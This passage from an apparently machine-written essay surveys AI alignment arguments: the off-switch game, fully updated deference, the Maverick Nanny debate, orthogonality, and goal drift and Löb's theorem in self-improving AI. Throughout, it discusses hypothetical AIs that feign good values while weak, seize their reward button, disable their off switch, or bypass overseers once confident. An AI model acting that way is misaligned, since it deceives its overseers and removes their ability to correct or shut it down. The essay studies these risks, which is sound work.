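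Knowing what people want makes a machine more useful if it cares about those wants and more dangerous if it doesn't. An uncaring machine without this knowledge would probably reveal its indifference, and the directors could shut it down. Loosemore had good reason to doubt that a machine so ignorant could outwit humanity, but his doubt doesn't apply to one that knows exactly what people will object to.

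A machine that understands what its makers want without caring about it can also behave for a long time like one that does care. In a comment on Bensinger's essay, Yudkowsky imagined makers who press a reward button whenever their machine acts morally. While the machine is weak, it behaves well because that gets the button pressed. When it is nearly as smart as its makers, it has a reason to tell them that the button has taught it to be good. Once it can overpower them, it takes control of the button and turns everything it can reach into equipment for pressing it, even though it may have understood morality for most of that time.

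*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues against the hope that a machine that cared a little about people would leave them at least a small share of the world. A machine might set something aside for us if it had all human values but gave them little weight, but it need not if it had picked up only some of them. For example, it might care slightly about human laughter and find that recordings satisfy it. For people to flourish, flourishing people have to be part of the outcome the machine likes best among those it can reach.

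This argument is most worrying if nobody can correct the machine later. Another commenter asked Bensinger whether a machine that cared only approximately about what its creators want might be good enough if it couldn't improve itself very fast, since people could then use it to help design better ones. The machine would need to accept correction in the meantime.

### The off-switch game

A machine that cares what people want may accept correction because it doesn't know what they want. Many researchers expect machines to resist being switched off because, as Omohundro argued, survival helps with most goals. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three co-authors looked for an exception in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). They describe a robot whose goal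 is to do whatever is best for a human, by the human's own standards. The robot has a plan but isn't sure what the human would think of it. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot runs the hospital and has a plan for reorganising the wards. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the directors and a 20% chance that it is worth minus 20. The directors know which is true.

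| The robot's choice | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best because the directors stop the plan only if it is bad, and the robot doesn't want to carry out a bad plan. If $U$ is the plan's value to a human who always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

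$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The expression gives the advantage as the smaller of two numbers, the expected benefit of a good plan, which is 8 here, and the expected harm of a bad one, which is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

This works only if the directors' decision tells the robot something about the plan. If they tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 2 points and going ahead would be worth 4. If they chose wrongly a third of the time, both would be worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

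They also give a formula for humans who sometimes choose wrongly. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $h(U)$ is the chance that the human lets the plan go ahead, and $h'(U)$ is how quickly that chance rises as the plan gets better. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and when the human's decisions depend more closely on the plan's value. It loses more when its best guess is far from zero and the human is likely to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the bell curve and this model of human error as unrealistic in most cases. It works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes.

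Designers can't solve the problem just by making a robot very unsure of itself. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified was less useful to people, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the machine has learned enough

The robot has less reason to wait as it learns. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that the plan for the wards is good. Going ahead is then worth 9.7 points, and waiting is worth 9.9 if the directors never make a mistake. If they choose wrongly more than about 2% of the time, the robot does better to bypass them. Once it is completely certain, it does better to bypass them if there is any chance they will choose wrongly.

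Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, adds an option that the game leaves out. The machine can stop people from switching it off, study them until it has learned all it can, and then do what it believes is best. Suppose the directors choose wrongly 10% of the time, so that waiting for their decision is worth 6.8 points. If the robot could disable its switch and then find out for certain whether the plan was good, it would get 8. A clever machine can foresee this, so it may start resisting while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in their model, where the robot can learn only from the human's decision about the switch.

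If the machine has learned what people want, it might do little harm when it stops deferring to them. The danger is that its makers gave it the wrong rule for learning this. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It guesses blue, and its makers try to shut it down. They argue that it should let them take over because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The machine asks what the colour is, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about what people wanted and tried to find out, but only about their favourite colour, because its goal mentioned no other preference.

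Russell replied that the post underrated the progress in having a machine look for human values. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, he argued, writing down a method and proving that it works is a real advance, even though it isn't yet the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that nobody had such a rule, and that a machine with a faulty one would still have no reason to let people switch it off. Russell maintained that the machine would let them, for the reasons in the original paper.

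Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports Yudkowsky's view that the rule is hard to find, since a machine that starts with wrong assumptions about which human actions are mistakes can't correct them by watching people. The off-switch game shows that a machine can be safe without knowing what people want, as long as it aims to find out and expects them to know better. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built that concern for people into the robot from the start, and Bensinger asked how programmers could do that.

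### Why caring should be the hard part

Kruel had a good reply to Bensinger's slogan. He argued that even a machine that doesn't care about people has to care about a lot to work at all. To overpower humanity, it must care about having accurate beliefs, making successful plans and not getting caught. If its makers can get it to care about all this, he asked, why should it be harder to make it care about understanding and doing what humans mean?

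Bensinger answered that it is relatively easy to make an AI care about something, but "what's hard is getting one to care about the right something." This is partly because accurate beliefs, good plans and a faster planner help with almost any final goal, so nobody has to make the AI care about them separately. Being good to people helps with far fewer goals, at least once the AI no longer depends on people. One commenter thought that being good to people might still help with some goals that are easier to program than Friendliness itself, and that the AI's makers could choose one of those.

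A commenter mentioned an autocorrect program that had supposedly changed "meditating" to "masturbating". Kruel agreed that current software fails in such ways, but asked how an AI could become superhumanly powerful if it didn't care about avoiding such mistakes. Bensinger said that the wrong word is a mistake only if you value what the user intended, whereas a false belief conflicts with the facts and will tend to interfere with whatever the machine is trying to do. A later comment describes a program that calculates a tennis ball's path perfectly but moves the racket out of the way because a programmer entered the wrong instruction, so teaching it more physics would only make it better at missing the ball.

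Someone else suggested giving the machine the goal of getting things right in general, including our intentions. But a machine can be right about our intentions and do nothing about them, just as the tennis program is right about where the ball will go.

Bensinger therefore has the stronger argument that competence alone wouldn't make a machine care about what people want. He is less convincing that caring is hard to instil. His main reason was that programmers would have to specify the right goal before the machine understood anything, which developers of language models don't have to do. They have to make the model's existing idea of what people mean help decide its actions, and Kruel could fairly ask why this should be harder than giving it any other goal.

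Yudkowsky answered in 2022 that nobody knew how to give a modern AI any chosen goal, even making paperclips. Programmers can reward a machine when a webcam shows paperclips, but they don't know how to make it care about the paperclips themselves rather than the picture. Russell objected that this applies only to systems built on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. If Yudkowsky is right, Kruel's comparison holds, but for a reason Kruel wouldn't have liked. Making a machine care about what people mean may be no harder than making it care about paperclips, because developers can't reliably do either.

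## Whether a machine that can rewrite itself would correct a mistaken goal

Suppose a machine's makers accidentally give it the wrong goal, and it later finds out. A person who notices a mistake in an instruction usually does what the writer meant. Some critics expect a self-improving machine to go further and correct the instruction itself, because it can edit its own code and has good reason to remove faults from it. If they are right, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also make itself safe.

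### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore made this case in his 2014 paper, which returns to the Maverick Nanny, his name for the machine that puts people on a dopamine drip to make them happy. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

One protection would be code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would do that before checking whether they minded. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he adds that the machine would skip the check only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else, and that they could easily rank it lower. That works if the check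 covers every plan, including plans to influence the people doing the checking. But the programmers then have to define influence, which is difficult because ordinary persuasion, such as a slide show, also changes brains.

His main argument is about a type of design he calls Canonical Logical AI, which he thinks his opponents take for granted. Such a machine stores its knowledge as symbols with clear meanings and combines them into statements, each with some degree of truth. It derives new statements by logical rules. Its goals are statements of the same kind. A planner breaks them into smaller steps and picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

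Loosemore says that people who imagine these machines also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The machine may conclude that a plan has only a 90% chance of working, but it never considers that the reasoning behind its conclusions may have gone wrong, whatever the evidence. Any intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its information may be out of date and its probabilities may be mistaken. Its engineers may also have introduced faults in the last update, and it often has to cut a search short. The machine therefore knows that it is fallible but has to behave as if it weren't. Loosemore thinks a machine with such a basic contradiction in its design would break down long before it could threaten anyone.

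Loosemore prefers an alternative called "swarm relaxation", in which a huge number of simple elements, many of them meaningless by themselves, affect one another through weak constraints. The system tries to satisfy these constraints but can break one if enough others oppose it. Suppose the hospital's system is considering whether to sedate a man who has refused an operation. The prospect of curing him counts in favor of sedation. His refusal, the law, his family's distress and the directors' objections count against it, and no single consideration decides the matter. The system's goals work the same way, so one badly worded sentence can't misdirect it. Loosemore counted about seven billion people as working examples of this design, and no logical machine with anything like general human ability.

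Loosemore ends by imagining engineers who have nearly built a human-level logical AI and ask it to help redesign itself. It would tell them about the contradiction and recommend switching to swarm relaxation, because it would expect to become more unstable otherwise. It could recommend this without caring about human values. But the new design would give the checking code the final decision on every plan, which would make the machine safe as a side effect. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI will never turn into a Maverick Nanny.

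### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

The main reply is that a machine can doubt everything on Loosemore's list without doubting its final goal, because a goal isn't a belief that could turn out false. Suppose the Nanny's goal is to raise a certain pleasure signal in people's brains. It believes that the drip will raise the signal, and if it ignored experiments showing the opposite, it would be as broken as Loosemore says. But it can accept at once that people hate the plan, which contradicts none of its other beliefs because it never thought that people wanted the drip.

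Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the Nanny that its reasoning sometimes fails, and that a design error that makes it act against their intentions is "a perfect example" of such a failure. His argument fails at this step because the programmers made that error. The Nanny reasoned correctly from a goal they hadn't meant to give it.

A commenter under the longer version asked why a machine told to maximise one definition of benevolence would replace it with the definition its programmers would have preferred. Loosemore answered that he had been using "benevolence" in its normal sense, and that the commenter was only repeating the position his paper had demolished. But his answer doesn't explain why the machine would adopt the normal sense over the one in its code.

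System C's only standard is the number of files marked "cured". If it replaced that goal with the one its makers intended, it would cure 40 patients a day but mark 40 files instead of 1,000, which is much worse by its current standard.

Programmers can, however, design a machine whose goal is something it has beliefs about. In *Machines learning values*, Steve Petersen (2020) discusses an example from Nick Bostrom in which a machine's final goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in a sealed envelope. Petersen explains that the machine would study Bostrom, keep revising its guess and avoid hurting people in the meantime, because the envelope probably forbids it. Learning would change the machine's beliefs about the goal, but not the goal itself. The machine would therefore correct any wrong guess about the envelope's contents, but not a mistake by whoever sealed it. If Bostrom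 had put in the wrong sheet of paper, the machine might learn that he had and still do what was written on it.

### Is the goal behind a wall?

Loosemore's defenders object that the main reply to him assumes a goal module kept separate from everything the machine learns, like AlphaZero's fixed rule for what counts as a win. A comment under the forum post *Learning values versus learning knowledge* suggests that programmers could instead have an AI look for gaps in its knowledge, try to fill them, and halt if it finds a conflict.

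This is a good objection to anyone who thinks every possible AI would keep a mistaken goal. But programmers have to build a machine to halt at a conflict, and they have to specify which conflicts matter. If they told a machine to cure a disease that has always been fatal, its goal would conflict with everything it had read about the disease, but they wouldn't want it to halt. Loosemore had claimed that even a badly designed machine would correct itself, not just that a careful team could build one that did.

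Swarm relaxation doesn't get rid of the problem either, because the constraints and their strengths together act as a final goal. If the constraint on symptom count is strong and the one on the directors' objections is weak, the hospital's system will sedate the man. Having many constraints could make this less likely if their errors were independent, because a great many would have to be wrong at once. If each of 1,000 constraints had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them were wrong would be practically zero. But a system that learned them all from records in which staff wrote "well" whenever a patient stopped complaining could have hundreds of constraints that are wrong in the same way.

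Kaj Sotala, who had written for MIRI, came to accept part of Loosemore's case. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), he imagines programmers who train an AI on harder and harder requests, from stacking blocks to writing a sonnet. To carry out each one, the AI has to know a good deal about what the programmers intend. An AI that took "make people happy" as an instruction to put people on dopamine drips would have misread earlier requests too, and the programmers would have noticed.

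Sotala then separates two claims that he thinks MIRI had conflated. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can harm people without being hostile, by not caring about some of the things they care about. The Difficulty Thesis is that even careful engineers may fail to make an AI care about human values in the right way. He thinks MIRI's arguments supported only the first, and he defends a weaker version of the second, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

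One of Sotala's reasons is that an AI might learn human-like values, act on them in every test, and later extend them in a direction that people wouldn't. He suggests that our values depend partly on our needs. People who enjoy meat have a motive to resist the idea that a cow's life matters as much as a person's. A machine that doesn't eat has no such motive and might accept the idea quickly. It would be reflecting on its values and revising them, as the critics expect, and it might well regard the change as a correction, though its makers might not agree.

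### What neural networks resemble

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. They take in a great deal of context at once, and their individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. Loosemore said swarm relaxation had more in common with such networks than with logical AI, so he was broadly right about which kind of design would become generally capable first.

Language models also seem to be less literal than the machines he criticised. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports an argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that these models consistently understand morality well, and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. It adds that we can't assume a superintelligence would need to receive its goals in a more primitive way. But it accepts that a system's goals may generalise wrongly to some degree in new situations.

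A neural network doesn't automatically come with the checking code that Loosemore wanted to make the final decision, and its training often keeps the scoring out of its control. In reinforcement learning, a program outside the network scores what it does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The network can't use evidence of what the programmers meant to revise the score. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, notes that developers can train a system to do extremely well by almost any scoring rule, including a faulty one. He sees this as some evidence that an AI's goals are independent of its ability. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because it earned points, and more skill only made them better at collecting those points.

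These examples are weaker evidence about a machine that can reflect, because a game-playing program can't evaluate whether circling is worthwhile. Dung also treats the scoring rule as the system's final goal, which is reasonable for a game player. But training strengthens whatever in the network led to high scores rather than copying the rule into it, so a language model could end up pursuing something that matches neither the score nor its makers' intentions. Dung leaves open whether every scoring rule could teach a system a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If some couldn't, there would be some limits on the goals a broadly capable system could have.

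A network with no isolated goal module can more easily use what it knows about its makers when deciding what to do, but whether that knowledge affects its decisions depends on what training rewarded.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Some philosophers doubt the danger for reasons that don't depend on any particular design. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The orthogonality thesis is more modest than that, since it claims only that nearly any combination is possible. But Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that even the modest claim doesn't fit with the rest of the argument for danger. They state that argument in two premises:

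1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.

2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

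Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. If it has only instrumental intelligence, they find it hard to see why it would be dangerous, because a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, the program would have to realise that people might turn it off and that this would stop it winning. They ask why a program that could realise this would never see the point of reflecting on its goals.

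Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. According to the people who fear such a machine, it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but it couldn't arrive at the thought that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find the line between these two thoughts arbitrary.

The argument depends on the premise that a machine able to examine its final goal would find some reason to change it. The human examples don't show this. The adult who lets the child win already wanted the child to be happy, and the general who gives up a battle already wanted to win the war. People want many things, and reflection often means weighing one want against another. A machine with a single final goal would have no other want to weigh against it.

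### The paperclip maximiser thinks it over

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could think every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but argues that it wouldn't have to accept them all. A clever machine is less likely than a stupid one to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. He argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for a machine that cares only about Go, because under its own utility function their deaths matter only if they affect its games.

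The machine would know, however, that people mean something else by words like "negative utility", and Häggström considers that case too. Suppose the term means more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine can then agree that killing everyone has negative utility and carry on, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

He also considers a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether protecting ecosystems might be a better goal. Like System C, it would judge the change by the goal it already has, so it would nearly always keep that goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't discover a more fundamental standard and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

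Häggström thinks a machine built to maximise paperclips might change its goal under a threat. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it along with every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the threat may not work on a machine that follows functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice that some of its supporters favour partly because it resists blackmail. So a machine can give up its final goal if doing so serves that goal. Merely telling it that the goal was a mistake gives it no such reason, because changing the goal wouldn't lead to more paperclips.

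Häggström's answer to Lindenfors assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, and he admits that this makes the answer a little circular. The assumption would fail if three controversial claims were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it.

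Even if the Tall Order were true, a machine that corrected its goal to match objective morality might kill people, including those who built it. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure matters morally. If so, a machine that discovered this and acted on it would convert as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

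Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström. As a machine reflects, its goal might change and settle at one of several end points, depending on where the goal started. Its makers would then need to start the goal close enough to a good end point, but not get it exactly right. In that case, *The Maverick Nanny* would be wrong about the worst designs but right about the nearly good ones. But a machine may not be open to such change. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that a machine can't begin as a blank slate, because it would have no motive to learn anything, and that most values give it a motive to prevent further changes to those values.

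### Working out what a paperclip is

Petersen thinks a machine would have to reflect on its final goal because nobody could tell it exactly what the goal was. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves a great deal open. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or simulated ones. He also asks whether a paperclip still counts if it can never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out the answers. He argues that this would lead it towards ethics:

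1. Learning a final goal seems impossible, because the machine would need a standard to judge the goal by, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen's way out is coherence, which means making its beliefs, plans and half-specified goals fit together. He thinks this is enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

2. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. Petersen borrows a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. She doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, and has to hire thugs to drag her there.

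3. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor with the same goal.

4. The same is true of the past. The machine is a successor of its human designers, so working out its own goal involves working out theirs. It can guess why people want paperclips and will make useful ones.

5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's either. Reasoning about how to make all these goals fit together is more or less what ethics is.

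The argument depends on its fourth step, which is also its weakest and which Petersen says is his own addition to ideas he finds in Bostrom. A machine has a reason to cooperate with its successors, because they can carry on its work, but it has no similar reason to do what its designers hoped. It could treat their hopes as a fact about its history, just as people can know what natural selection favoured without adopting it as a goal. Coherence alone doesn't rule out terrible goals, and Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

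The argument also doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify completely. Petersen admits that if engineers could define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, "we would still be in serious trouble." System C has a goal like this, because a file either carries the mark or doesn't. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and in 2020 he called this pretty cold comfort.

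His later paper adds a danger that the critics overlook. A machine that can revise its final goals may revise them to suit itself, so this ability could spoil a good goal as easily as it repairs a bad one. Wishful thinking is believing that things are as we want them to be. Petersen calls the reverse "thinkful wishing", in which we come to want whatever we can easily get, like someone who decides that the grapes out of reach are probably sour. If the hospital's system could revise its idea of "well", it might move towards a definition that sedated patients satisfy.

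### Moral understanding and moral motivation

Dung thinks Müller and Cannon misread the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could reason better than anyone about what it ought to do, and write the best papers in ethics, without having any motive to act on its conclusions.

He says the same about an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suspects that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other facts depend on each other. If so, removing the first ability from an AI might seriously damage the second. Railton may be right, but this would show only that a very intelligent machine is likely to have moral abilities.

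*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction, makes the inference that Dung rejects. It reports that a language model given the paperclip scenario understood nuance, ethics and human intentions, and presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. Misinterpreted orders were the most common reason for machines' bad decisions in the stories, at 14.8%. The model's answers suggest that real machines may avoid that mistake, but don't show what a machine would do if it understood its orders and had a different goal.

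Moral internalism is a harder problem for Dung. Its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. If there are also moral truths that a superintelligence could discover, it seems these would have to motivate it. Both views have substantial support among philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism.

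Dung grants strong internalism but argues that it still doesn't help. Internalists have long had to explain amoralists, people who know all the moral arguments and feel no pull from them. They usually reply that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" isn't making a genuine moral judgement. They would have to say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Such a machine could still exist, even if internalists are right about how to describe it.

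Dung's own argument rests on the premise that something can motivate a machine only if it contributes to a goal the machine already has. People seem to be a counterexample, since they often change even their deepest goals. Dung answers that a machine's final goal may be more like our drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. People on hunger strike override the drive to eat, but for the sake of something else they care about, which fits his premise.

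It also shows how a machine could correct a mistaken goal without breaking Dung's rule. A language model trained on human writing and human feedback may have many tendencies that partly conflict, including a tendency to do what people mean. If it found that one of its other goals came from a mistake, that tendency would give it a motive to fix the goal. The motive would have to be strong enough, and the model's makers would have had to put it there.

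## Whether a machine must know how to pass on its own goal

A machine that has a reason to keep its goal, or to correct it, still has to get the right goal into whatever it becomes, just as its makers had to when they built it. That gives the critics another argument. If a machine can't become much more capable without learning how to give a new mind a chosen goal, then a superintelligence will know how to do what its makers got wrong, and the makers might be able to use that knowledge.

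According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, a human trying to build an AI that will reliably help with the human's goals faces the same kind of problem as an agent trying to make sure it can trust its future selves with its own goals. The machine has no automatic advantage, because it may not fully understand its goals either.

### Improving first and checking later

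Yudkowsky thought a machine could improve a good deal before it learned to protect its goal. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 post that lists his positions without defending them, he expected an AI built by researchers with only shallow insight to begin by improving itself haphazardly. The changes would make it more capable overall, but some might also alter its goal, which is called **value drift**. Eventually it would become clever enough to guarantee that a change would not alter its goal, and from then on its values would "freeze (forever)".

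Even System B's goal, which really is to cure patients, could drift. Suppose B judges its plans by predicting the results of a full medical examination. To plan faster, it adds a quick estimate based on a questionnaire, which agrees with the examination 99 times out of 100. A few versions later, it deletes the slow prediction because the quick one seems to do the same job. The next version pursues good questionnaire results, and may find that coaching patients is the easiest way to get them. Each version judged its own change to be an improvement. If B now learns to protect its goal, it will protect the goal of getting good questionnaire results instead of the original goal of curing patients.

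In this story, B knows how to improve itself before it knows how to pass on its goal. The goal that finally becomes fixed may differ from both the one its makers wanted and the one they coded.

Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that an AI could change itself a billion times in a row without ever making a change that might alter its values. To keep the total risk of drift below 1%, the risk from each change would have to be about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing could hardly establish a risk that low, so mathematical proof looked more promising.

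### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to work out how a machine could prove that its successors were safe. Yudkowsky announced their draft paper in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with goals like its own, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to the obvious way of building one.

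Suppose a machine controls a hospital's medicines and gives a patient a drug only after proving that the drug is safe. It considers handing the job to a faster successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms.

1. By its own rule, the machine may build the successor only if it can prove that every drug the successor gives will be safe.

2. It can't check those drugs one by one, because it doesn't know which ones the successor will choose. A successor that never did anything unforeseen would hardly be worth building.

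3. It does know that the successor will give a drug only after proving it safe. So it needs one more premise, that whatever the successor proves is true.

4. The successor uses the same axioms, so this premise amounts to "whatever I can prove is true".

5. Löb's theorem implies that the machine can't prove this, unless its axioms contradict one another.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any logical system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If $\Box X$ means that the system can prove $X$, then

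$$\text{if the system proves } \Box X \rightarrow X, \text{ then it proves } X.$$

If a machine could prove the statement "if I can prove that cyanide is safe, then cyanide is safe", it could also prove that cyanide is safe, even though the statement seems harmless to accept. A machine that could prove such a conditional for every statement could prove anything.

The reason involves a sentence that refers to itself. Let $S$ be the sentence "if $S$ is provable, then $X$". If the system can prove $S$, it can also prove that $S$ is provable, by checking the proof, and $X$ follows from the two together. The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves that if $S$ is provable, $X$ is provable. Add the assumption that $X$ is true if it is provable, and the system can prove that if $S$ is provable, $X$ is true, which is $S$ itself. Having proved $S$, the system can prove that $S$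 is provable, and so it proves $X$.

The machine can still trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But that successor would in turn need a successor with even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before, even though the machine was designed to get cleverer.

### Ways around it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions themselves. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that their paper contains two ways to construct an endless chain of agents, each able to justify activating the next, without their powers of proof ever falling below a level set at the start. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits.

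*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes another approach. It describes agents that are confident in particular beliefs that they have strong evidence for, but have no general confidence in their beliefs. Most people are probably like this, since they trust their arithmetic without believing that they are never wrong. Löb's theorem doesn't hold in the agents' logic.

The obstacle also depends on the machine reasoning by proof. Hibbard objected that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. They count one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance.

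Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If its success depends only on how it behaves, the agent never does better by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. They find this unsatisfying, since no powerful agent could plan everything at once. They also prove a version for an agent that decides one situation at a time and doesn't know what it will choose later. This version assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best choice before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

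These theorems describe agents with no reason to change themselves. They don't show how to build a smarter agent with the same goal, and Demski and colleagues say that such theorems are far from yielding much practical advice.

### Checking a successor by testing it

A machine could test its successors instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this too. Suppose a checking program must always reach a decision, and must approve all real improvements and nothing else. Someone can then write a new version that runs the checker on itself, fails at its task if the checker approves it, and succeeds if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help. A checker that requires a proof, as the Gödel machine does, can avoid approving bad changes, but it will miss infinitely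 many good ones.

The trick stops working if every test has a time limit, because the new version can't finish running the checker in time. But a time limit makes drift possible again. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to pass a timed test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough at one task and unable to do another. Its score rises with every update, and after five updates it scores 5 but can do only five of the ten tasks. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

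Moser and colleagues point out that their impossibility results concern the worst case and don't rule out self-improvement. A machine can miss some good changes and still improve. But it has the same difficulty as its makers, since the tests it can finish may not measure everything its goal requires.

### Would a machine refuse to improve itself?

If passing on a goal is this difficult, a sensible machine might choose not to improve itself. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). He accepts the usual case for fearing superintelligent AI and applies it to a machine considering whether to build one. His argument has three premises.

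A machine that builds a more powerful successor would have reason to fear it. Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds such a successor and sends it to collect steel. The new machine may start by dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Copying the goal exactly might not help, because if each machine gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the copy will compete with the original.

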